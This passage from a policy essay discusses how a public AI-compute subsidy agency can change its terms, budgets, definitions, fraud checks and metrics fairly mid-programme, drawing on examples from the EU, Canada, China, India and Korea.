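Bidders can plan for a change in terms if they know its limits. In its AI Gigafactories call, EuroHPC JU reserved the right to change the first contract's mix of services by up to 10%, and required that computing bought in the later expansion cost no more per unit of performance than in the original offer. Canada announced in its programme guide that it would pay half the cost of foreign cloud computing only until 31 March 2027. An end date like this gives users a reason to bring invoices forward, as Chinese bus makers did when they licensed unfinished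 buses before subsidy rates fell. Basing payment on the date of use removes most of that incentive.

Reducing payments after users have already spent their own money is much harder to defend. Under Jiangxi province's 2026 voucher rules, officials lower the subsidy rate if approved claims exceed the year's budget. If users of the €100 million fund claimed €150 million in refunds at a 30% rate, the rate would fall to 20%, and a firm that had rented computing because of the higher rate would lose a third of its refund. The agency can avoid this by reserving money when it approves an application and releasing it if the user doesn't start on time. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a public register of subsidised users, lists the date by which each must start.

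The agency should change definitions only for later applicants, and with three months' notice, so that companies don't find out what a rule means after applying, as Naver did in Korea. It should also answer written questions about borderline cases, publish the answers, and honour them until the next round.

Officials can change checks at short notice, because an honest user does not plan around the chance of an inspection. The Public Sector Fraud Authority lists a significant change in spending, a change in controls and the discovery of fraud as reasons to review a risk assessment. If officials find shell users in one city, they can start visiting new firms there the next day.

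Some loopholes are not worth closing in the middle of a round. If a loophole costs €1 million a year and closing it would make 5,000 users each spend €400 on new paperwork, the paperwork would cost €2 million, twice the annual cost of the loophole.

The metric may also become obsolete, because many small firms now pay a provider for each token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, instead of renting accelerators. Shanghai already offers separate vouchers for this. If most of the agency's users switch, accelerator hours will no longer measure access to AI, and the agency should close the programme to new applicants and write a new condition. It would have to start by listing the ways to cheat again, because a short program can generate millions of pointless tokens overnight.
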